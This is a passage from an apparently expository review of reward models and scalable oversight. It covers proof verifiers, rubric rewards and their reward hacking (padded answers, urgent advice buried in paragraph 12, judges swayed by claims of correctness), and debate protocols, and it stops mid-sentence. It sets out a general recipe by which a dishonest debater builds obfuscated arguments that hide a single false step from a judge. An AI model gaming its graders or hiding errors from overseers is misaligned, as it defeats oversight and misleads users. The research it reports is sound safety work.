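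Rewarding the verifier only for matching the experts' scores left a loophole. Suppose line 9 of a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts give the proof 0. A verifier that answers 0 because of an imaginary error in line 4 gets the same reward as one that finds the real error in line 9. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors the verifier reported were real and justified its score, and they added this judgment to the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. However, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, they are not independent evidence that the reports improved.

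The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and part of its reward depended on how accurate that assessment was. Declaring a flawed proof complete lowered its reward, so the best strategy was to find the flaws and fix them before finishing.

As the proof writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the errors it reported. A proof got a low score if enough of those errors were confirmed and full marks if none were. These scores were used as labels to train a better verifier, which was then used to train a better proof writer. In the later rounds, nobody had to label proofs by hand.

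*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that its model reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. A model that had only learned to fool its verifier could not have done this. But the model used a lot of computing power to solve the problems, so the scores don't show how much of its success came from training against the verifier.

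Proofs are unusually well suited to a model judge. Everything the judge needs should be on the page, whereas judging a medical answer requires facts about the patient and about medicine. Mathematicians also largely agree on what makes a step valid, and true but irrelevant lines cannot make up for a fatal flaw. Extra computing power helps too, because the judge may need dozens of readings to find a division by zero but can easily confirm the error once it is found.

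The automatic labels can still be wrong if the verifier misses some kind of error on every reading. The flawed proof then gets full marks, and the next verifier learns to miss the same kind of error. Experts can catch this by auditing a sample of olympiad proofs, but it is harder for them to audit long proofs at the edge of their own knowledge.

### Turning a vague task into a checklist

Most requests don't call for a proof. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed training on checklists instead. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Each prompt has its own rubric, a list of items with weights. A model judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

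$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w*_i is the weight of item *i*, and *s*_i is 1 if the judge marks the item as met and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also include items that subtract points for bad behaviour.

The researchers reported HealthBench scores up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than when a model judge gave each answer a single overall rating. HealthBench, a test of health advice, also marks answers against rubrics, so part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy rubrics in general. Scale AI's promotional post *rubrics as rewards* presents the method as particularly useful against reward hacking.

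Suppose a woman writes that her father's face has started drooping on one side and his speech is slurred. A rubric for the reply might contain these items:

| Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer without the ambulance | Long answer with the ambulance in paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names stroke as a likely cause | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
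| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says not to give him food or drink | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions other possible causes | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Describes the tests a hospital would run | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses clear headings | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **61%** | **72%** | **100%** |

The short answer is the most useful in an emergency but gets the lowest score. The long answer that leaves out the ambulance makes up the lost points on easier items. The other long answer meets every item, but she may decide what to do before she reaches paragraph 12.

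### Rising scores and worsening answers

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions from other datasets. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers, and the researchers treated Claude's marks as the gold score. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, which was affordable for occasional tests but not for every answer in training.

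On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Even if Claude is a stricter marker, that would lower its scores by a similar amount throughout, not make them fall while the other judge's scores rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could also change as the policy changes, which this comparison cannot rule out.

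Their remedy borrows from dropout, an older technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. At each step they remove a random 30% or 50% of the items from each rubric and calculate the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. In the stroke example, headings would earn points only on steps that kept that item. The company advertises the method as a one-line fix on its research site, Scale Labs.

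| Share of items dropped | Average gold score late in training, medicine | Average gold score late in training, science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed each policy's best score, but mainly slowed the decline afterwards. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. Even with dropout, the training judge accepted 88% of the items at the end, while Claude accepted only 53%. On the medical rubrics, dropping 60% of the items made the gold score slightly worse than no dropout.

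A result from Yang and colleagues may explain why the effect is limited. They show that, before the rewards are rescaled, dropout leaves an answer's average advantage over the other answers unchanged except for a constant factor. Headings therefore still receive their usual share of the reward over many steps. Dropout only adds noise, and it adds the most when an answer's lead depends on a single item. The researchers think this slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they present that as an intuition, not an established explanation.

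Near-duplicate items weaken dropout further. If three items all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried "block dropout", which removes similar items as a group, and reported further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

These gains are less certain than they look, because the researchers ran almost every configuration only once. They ran one configuration twice, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics with half the items dropped. One run averaged 26.2%, three points above the 23.2% average of the model trained without dropout, but the other averaged 23.1%, which is no improvement. The largest reported gain from block dropout comes from one pair of runs in this same configuration, and in the other pair block dropout did about one point worse than ordinary dropout.

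### Better judges and missing items

A more accurate judge helps more than dropout, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, checking both against a panel of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, agreed with the panel on about 92% of items, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

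Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, all three panel models rejected 39% of these in medicine near the start of training and 65% near the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the specific one. In the stroke example, a judge might accept "every minute matters" as an instruction to note when the symptoms began.

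*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. The researchers changed the prompt so that the judge had to quote supporting text for each content item, which lowered the scores. Dropout seems unlikely to prevent this, since a claim of correctness could influence the verdict on whichever items remain.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested what happens when the grading is good but the rubric is incomplete. They had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored about one point higher than the original model for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for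 relevance and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

The balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% went to checking that statements were true or that the answer did not contain something. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could mislead. The researchers note that this is a correlation and that they did not test whether changing the balance would help.

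They also propose a warning sign that needs no stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training. But the difference tracked how well answers met the rubric, so it could miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

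Other researchers try to repair the checklist. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues add criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, because they consider fixed rubrics vulnerable to hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to fix defects before training starts, which could complement dropout.

### A test from outside Scale

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which came partly out of an internship at ByteDance, confirms the basic problem and attributes it to the way rubrics combine their items. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. Appropriateness was the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

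Ordinary rubric training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers detected the incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning an extra condition.

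They then kept the items the same and changed only how the reward combined them. One version grouped related items and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. In the stroke example, suppose the ambulance, the likely cause and the time of onset form one group and everything else forms another. The long answer without the ambulance then drops from 72% to 39%, below the short answer's 61%. The answer with the ambulance in paragraph 12 still scores 100%, so the full method, ProRubric, adds a failure clause to each group. If the first group's clause denies credit to answers that delay urgent care, that answer also drops to 39%.

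| Medical training of the smaller model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Items added up separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Items added up separately, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly any better, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning much. Giving one overall mark for the whole list worked about as well as ProRubric and clearly better than adding up separate verdicts, so in medicine, splitting the judgement into independent items made the training worse.

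None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level. ProRubric still adds up scores across groups, so extra material still raises the reward, and the model trained on it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset worked better, reaching an appropriateness of 66.3 with similar coverage, but it lowered the model's scores on medical and science exams by more than five points each.

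A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria, so the scores are not clinicians' own judgments. The researchers repeated each main training run three times, which makes their comparisons more reliable than those in the dropout study. They did not test dropout, so the evidence for its reported gains still comes from Yang and colleagues.

### When a serious flaw can sink the score

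The designs that held up best let one serious flaw lower the reward for the whole answer. DeepSeek's verifier gives 0 to a proof with a fatal error, however good the rest is, and Cheng and colleagues' step rewards depend on the weakest step. Policies most easily exploited rewards that added up points, where easy points could make up for missing hard ones.

But this only works if the judge can recognise the flaw and is instructed to look for it. For a proof, an instruction to check that every step is valid and nothing is missing covers nearly everything that matters. For a medical answer, someone has to anticipate that the model being trained might leave the advice to call an ambulance until paragraph 12. This may be why grouping the items recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness in medicine. In science, grouping the original items helped even less, and the researchers had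 to rewrite them as well.

Training on summed rubric scores doesn't always fail. In the study from outside Scale, ordinary rubric training raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks, though the researchers don't know why. *Chasing the Tail* reports that rubrics greatly reduce over-optimisation when their items distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. Carefully written items may therefore make summing scores safer, at least for a while.

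In science, it is unclear how much damage the training did, because two models that compared answers without a rubric disagreed sharply. One picked the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time and the other about 90%. For the medical questions, physicians could write separate criteria, and these revealed a decline that the training score did not show.

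## What if the flaw is hidden where nobody can find it?

Rejecting an answer for one serious flaw only works if somebody finds the flaw, which in debate is the opponent's job. The 2018 proposal assumed that a false argument must fail at some step and that a skilled opponent could show the judge where. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began testing this with people. They found ways to prevent several kinds of cheating, but none of their rule changes stopped one tactic. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long that neither side knew where it went wrong.

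### Debating physics in front of a layperson

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates between two people who understood a physics problem, held in front of a judge who did not. One debater gave the right answer and argued honestly. The other defended a wrong answer by any means the rules allowed. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

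The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. This was because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, not just a small edge over chance. Their early free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The judges also had to be careful thinkers who would find the physics hard. Barnes and Christiano accepted people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong (*Debate update*, 2020).

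### Closing the loopholes

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them or keep returning to the most persuasive part of the argument. The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters state their claims and object to each other's. The next round covers only one of the disputed claims, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

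This made ambiguity a bigger problem, because debaters had to refer to unfamiliar ideas in very little space. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was challenged.

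Cross-examination makes a flaw harder to hide. The rules call for saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy gives a consistent definition of a term, the honest debater knows which claim to attack, and if it gives conflicting ones, he or she can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

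In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle a larger class of problems, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Like the original PSPACE result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

A dishonest debater could also mislead with claims that were all true, so the researchers added a question to each round about which answer the claims best supported. The honest debater could then challenge the impression the claims gave without having to find a false one.

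For uncertain claims, the researchers switched to a scoring rule that severely penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the point went to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest estimate averages −0.10 and the exaggerated one −0.18, so honesty does better over many debates.

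### One bad step in a thousand

Even with these rules, the dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has a false conclusion, but only a few of its many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Both debaters therefore know that RSA-2048 has prime factors, but neither knows what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, chooses a number *X* and argues as follows:

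1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one to attack could use that ability to find the factors, which no known method can do. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range this way, and the honest debater has to guess each time.

Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought there was a 50% chance that the argument contained a false step, finding that one step is correct lowers this only to 49.97%. After checking 500 different steps without finding an error, the judge should still think there is a 33% chance that one exists. Checking 900 steps lowers this to 9%, but by then debate has saved hardly any work.

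The honest debater may also need 1,000 steps to prove a true conclusion. The dishonest debater can then object that one of the steps must be wrong, without being able to say which, just as an honest debater would when facing an obfuscated argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who cannot point to an error, and a step that looks fine when checked. Accepting arguments that nobody can refute lets false ones through, but rejecting every long argument that an opponent doubts also rejects true ones.

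Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime-factor example would cause trouble in practice, because it is too easy to recognise. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a proof that the number isn't prime. The judge could then treat a failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, without treating a failure to find a factor as evidence that none exists. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell good arguments from bad ones.

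### A recipe for hiding the error

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports their answer, then defends each of those statements in the same way.

Suppose the debater wants to prove a false claim *F* in formal logic. They choose an unrelated claim *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, then assert "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". The first statement is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true. The debater can split each statement again using new claims whose truth is equally uncertain. Splitting a false statement produces one true and one false statement, while splitting a true statement produces two true ones. After ten rounds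 there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the error without examining every part. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. They mapped parts of two honest arguments and had already reached about 30 claims in each, where the largest disagreement over a final claim was between nearly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

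This is hard partly because experts don't always reach conclusions through arguments a layperson can follow. A physicist may know from experience that a particular way of setting up a problem usually leads to trouble. In the comments on the post, a reader suggested letting the honest debater argue that the opponent's whole approach was suspicious. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that an intuition built by solving many problems may be hard to defend in a debate.

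These experiments show that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but Barnes and Christiano don't report how often such arguments win, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Models might be better than people at constructing these arguments or at refuting them.

The result still undermines the hope that debaters could show that an enormous argument is sound by exploring a small part of it. If the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can generally trust only arguments short enough for them to write out in full, or robust enough to survive several mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main reason a debate might reach a different verdict from an examination of the whole argument.

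Amplification has a similar weakness. A model can split a question into smaller ones that it doesn't know how to answer, and the split may look just like a good one unless somebody works through the whole tree of questions.

### Calling the bluff with a planted problem

One possible defence is to test whether the dishonest debater can do what its argument requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this to the prime-factor example. The honest debater multiplies two secret primes to make a new number, then asks a fresh copy of the opponent which ranges contain a factor. If the copy confidently answers that none do, the honest debater can reveal the primes.

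This works only if the copy can't distinguish the planted problem from a real one. Otherwise it can admit ignorance about the planted problem and keep bluffing about the real one. The honest debater must also be able to create problems with known solutions, which is too hard for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions. The researchers therefore had examples where the method worked, but no general solution.

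### Asking for probabilities instead of an error

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the honest side to find the error. One model, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
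2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. This shows how likely each one is to be true and which ones might be wrong together.
5. The protocol randomly draws one combination according to those probabilities, works out whether it would make the claim true, and rewards or penalises the prover's correction from step 2.
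6. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim in place of the original claim. At the bottom of the tree, the judge settles the claim directly.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. After a small initial reward that depends on whether the prover's answer matches the estimator's first estimate, the reward in each round is

$$\text{prover's reward} = \rho^{-k}\, a\,(v-\hat p)$$

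Here *p̂* is the estimator's probability that the current claim is true. The prover sets *a* to 1 if it judges this probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. *k* is the number of rounds remaining, and ρ is a constant greater than 1, so later rounds count for more.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. It splits the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each range is free of factors. Exactly one range contains the smaller factor, but neither model has identified which. The estimator treats exactly one of the ten claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives each claim a 90% probability of being true, while the probability that all ten are true is zero.

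The prover must now choose a range and say in which direction the 90% is wrong. If it says "too low" and somebody could check the range directly, it would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, before the adjustment for the round. Its average gain is

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$$

The prover also earns zero on average by saying "too high". If it splits the range into ten again, the estimator can raise the probability for each part to 99%, then to 99.9% at the next level. The prover could profit only if it knew something about where the factor was. The estimator only has to describe its own uncertainty accurately, which it can do without finding the factor.

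An honest prover can earn a reward when the estimator gives a true claim too low a probability, such as 10%. If the estimator then gives high probabilities to subclaims that strongly support the claim, its estimates are inconsistent, and the prover collects a reward. If it gives the subclaims low probabilities too, the prover can follow one down the tree until the estimator corrects itself or the judge rules on a subclaim. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so the prover gains overall.

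### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can earn a minimum reward against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subclaim and find a sufficiently stable way to split the problem. Soundness means that, for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator of limited size that prevents it from profiting much from wrong answers. For a tree with *d* levels, the guarantees are

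$$\text{honest prover's average reward} \geq \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

$$\text{any prover's average reward} \leq \frac{\text{share of its answers that are correct}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

Giving the estimator more computing power can shrink the allowance η. (Completeness also allows for a small share of questions on which its conditions fail.) With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004. A prover that is right only half the time can earn at most about 0.002 plus η. The estimator must therefore keep η well below 0.002, or a lying prover could earn as much as an honest one.

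The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the right answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

The estimator in the proof can also use the prover's abilities, which roughly corresponds to training two similar models. The theorem does not cover a weak estimator facing a much stronger prover. Its guarantee also applies only to average rewards, so the judge might still favour the wrong side in a particular debate.

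### Stable and unstable splits

The honest prover's guarantee depends on stability, which limits how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the verdict on the main claim. A split is ρ-stable if, for every error rate ε,

$$P(\text{subclaim } i \text{ is misjudged})\leq\varepsilon \text{ for every } i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(\text{main claim is misjudged})\leq\rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold even if the errors occur in the most damaging combinations. The table gives the worst case when the chance of misjudging each subclaim is 1%. The last column gives 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply their bound on the estimator's size by this factor.

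| How the subclaims support the main claim | Smallest ρ | Chance of misjudging the main claim | Factor in the estimator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 must be true | 30 | Up to 30% | About 10²⁷ |
| Most of 30 studies must support a drug, and 20 do | 4 | Up to 4% | About 10²⁷ |
| At least two of three tests must pass, and all three do | 1.5 | Up to 1.5% | 512 |

When all 30 subclaims must be true, a single error makes the main claim fail, so errors that never coincide can add up to a 30% risk of failure. The drug example, adapted from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is much more stable, because five of the 20 favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority.

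Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number needed for a useful signal grows with ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. For three levels with 30 subclaims at each split, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 27,000 when ρ is 30, ignoring constant factors. The full tree has 27,000 leaves, so when splits are that unstable, debate loses its advantage over random checking.

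The last column shows a serious practical limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that each split has a small, fixed number of subclaims, because the estimator in their proof handles every possible combination. A long list of studies is stable, but handling every combination in a single step would take far too much computation. Three tests that back each other up are more manageable. The bound is for their construction, so a trained estimator might need much less computing power.

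In July 2026, the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability. The new definition limits the chance of error for each subclaim on its own, whereas the old one used probabilities that depended on other subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a theoretical study from October 2026, examines the corrected condition further and proposes a protocol tailored to the difficulty of each problem.

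### True claims that lose

The drawback of prover-estimator debate is that some true claims fail. If the prover has the right answer but can only support it with an unstable split, it may not receive the promised reward. This can happen with a long mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate everything after it. The developer could set ρ high enough to accept such a proof, but then the rewards would become tiny and the savings would disappear.

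Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, because a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain from an unstable split. That is reasonable when rejecting a good answer does little harm. But if an AI system correctly warns that a reactor design is dangerous and can't find a stable argument for the warning, rejecting the warning could be disastrous.

The protocol therefore doesn't solve the original problem of telling a sound long argument from an obfuscated one. If both are unstable, it can't reliably accept the sound one without also accepting the other. The honest arguments in the physics debates often depended on many claims all being true, so they might fail under this protocol too. The honest debaters might have found more robust arguments if the rules had rewarded them, but nobody has tested this.

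Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling different kinds of claims separately. A computer could check mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, and prover-estimator debate could be used for conclusions that rest on several pieces of imperfect evidence. It is unclear how much of what people want to ask AI systems falls into either group.

### Training the protocol on reading questions

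In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first end-to-end test with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that was also used in the experiments on misleading human raters. The prover defended a proposed answer and split it into subclaims. The estimator gave each subclaim a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue.

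Both models started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters. Larger language models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the oracle, the supposedly reliable judge at the bottom of the tree. The researchers asked for several verdicts on each final claim and took a majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration, using the oracle's verdicts to make its probabilities more accurate. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a full run. This roughly follows the theory, in which the estimator adapts to a prover whose strategy stays fixed.

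The estimator's Brier score is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. Zero is perfect, and an estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Some of the score's worst peaks disappeared during training, but it kept fluctuating and didn't steadily improve. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed.

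In a sample debate from a later run with a three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the passage. A run with an eight-billion-parameter model did not produce clear learning either, after 120 iterations over four days.

Guan and Hou conclude that the models fell into degenerate strategies and that the protocol's incentives don't reliably carry over to training. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the prover hardly learned anything. It barely changed during training and usually lost, so it had not learned to exploit the estimator.

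The comparison with untrained models is also unreliable. When the untrained estimator failed to give a valid probability, the calculation sometimes recorded a perfect Brier score of zero. This made the untrained estimator look better than it was, so the comparison may hide some improvement from training. The researchers report training curves but not final accuracy on the reading questions, which would have shown more directly whether the protocol helped.

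The experiment also didn't meet the theorem's conditions. An honest prover needs to find stable splits and answer its own subclaims, but these provers often couldn't write subclaims that made sense. If a subclaim is vague or irrelevant, even a capable oracle may judge it inconsistently, which gives both models a poor training signal. Guan and Hou acknowledge these problems and don't regard their results as a refutation. They also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their runs were too small and short to establish that.

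They also did not test whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for. They kept the debate trees shallow to save computing power, included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors and did not measure obfuscation. Their results show that a simple implementation with small models can fail before obfuscation becomes an issue.

They recommend first making sure the oracle's verdicts are consistent, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the two models adapt to each other. No published reply to prover-estimator debate or larger test of it seems to have appeared by October 2026, although researchers have trained models on simpler forms of debate at a larger scale.

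## Does an opposing critic keep the judge accurate?

Prover-estimator debate needs models that can split claims well and estimate probabilities accurately. In a simpler kind of debate, one model answers the question, a critic argues that the answer is wrong, and the judge decides. No model has to divide the whole answer into parts, because the critic's job is to find the part that matters.

A critic can also raise problems that a checklist misses. In the stroke example, the original rubric didn't cover the order of the advice, but a critic could point out that the ambulance isn't mentioned until paragraph 12. The judge can confirm this by checking the text.

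An opposing critic can mislead the judge by inventing faults. If the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects an answer, it has an incentive to attack correct answers too. A judge who couldn't check the answer must then check the objection, which may or may not be easier.

### Tests without training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises early research on critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and the 2024 work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code, found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, though the critics sometimes made up problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but their outputs were harder to criticise.

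In an early debate experiment, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue over QuALITY, the reading questions also used in the experiments on misleading raters. The debates lasted one or two turns, and judges did not become significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same questions but hid the story from the judge. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. The researchers hired about half of New York University's debating team, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. GPT-4 was not yet a good enough debater to produce the same benefit.

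In 2024, Khan and colleagues got similar results with language models as debaters, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that truthfulness improved as the debaters got better at winning. But again the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, so a debater could help the judge just by quoting the right passage. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also tested tasks where the judge could see everything, such as mathematics and logic. On these, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

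Making debaters more persuasive doesn't necessarily let them overpower the judge, because each one's opponent is more persuasive too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the models' abilities on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained no advantage over the judge. This assumes that both debaters really try to win. Elasky and colleagues add that in all four of the study's oversight games, including debate, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

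In most of these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) did train debaters on the reading questions, and judges became more accurate. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on debate leads a model to give better answers.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except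 in one comparison run where they also used them to set the rewards.

The same model wrote a solution as the solver, then read it as the critic and wrote a short argument against it. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone.

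To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

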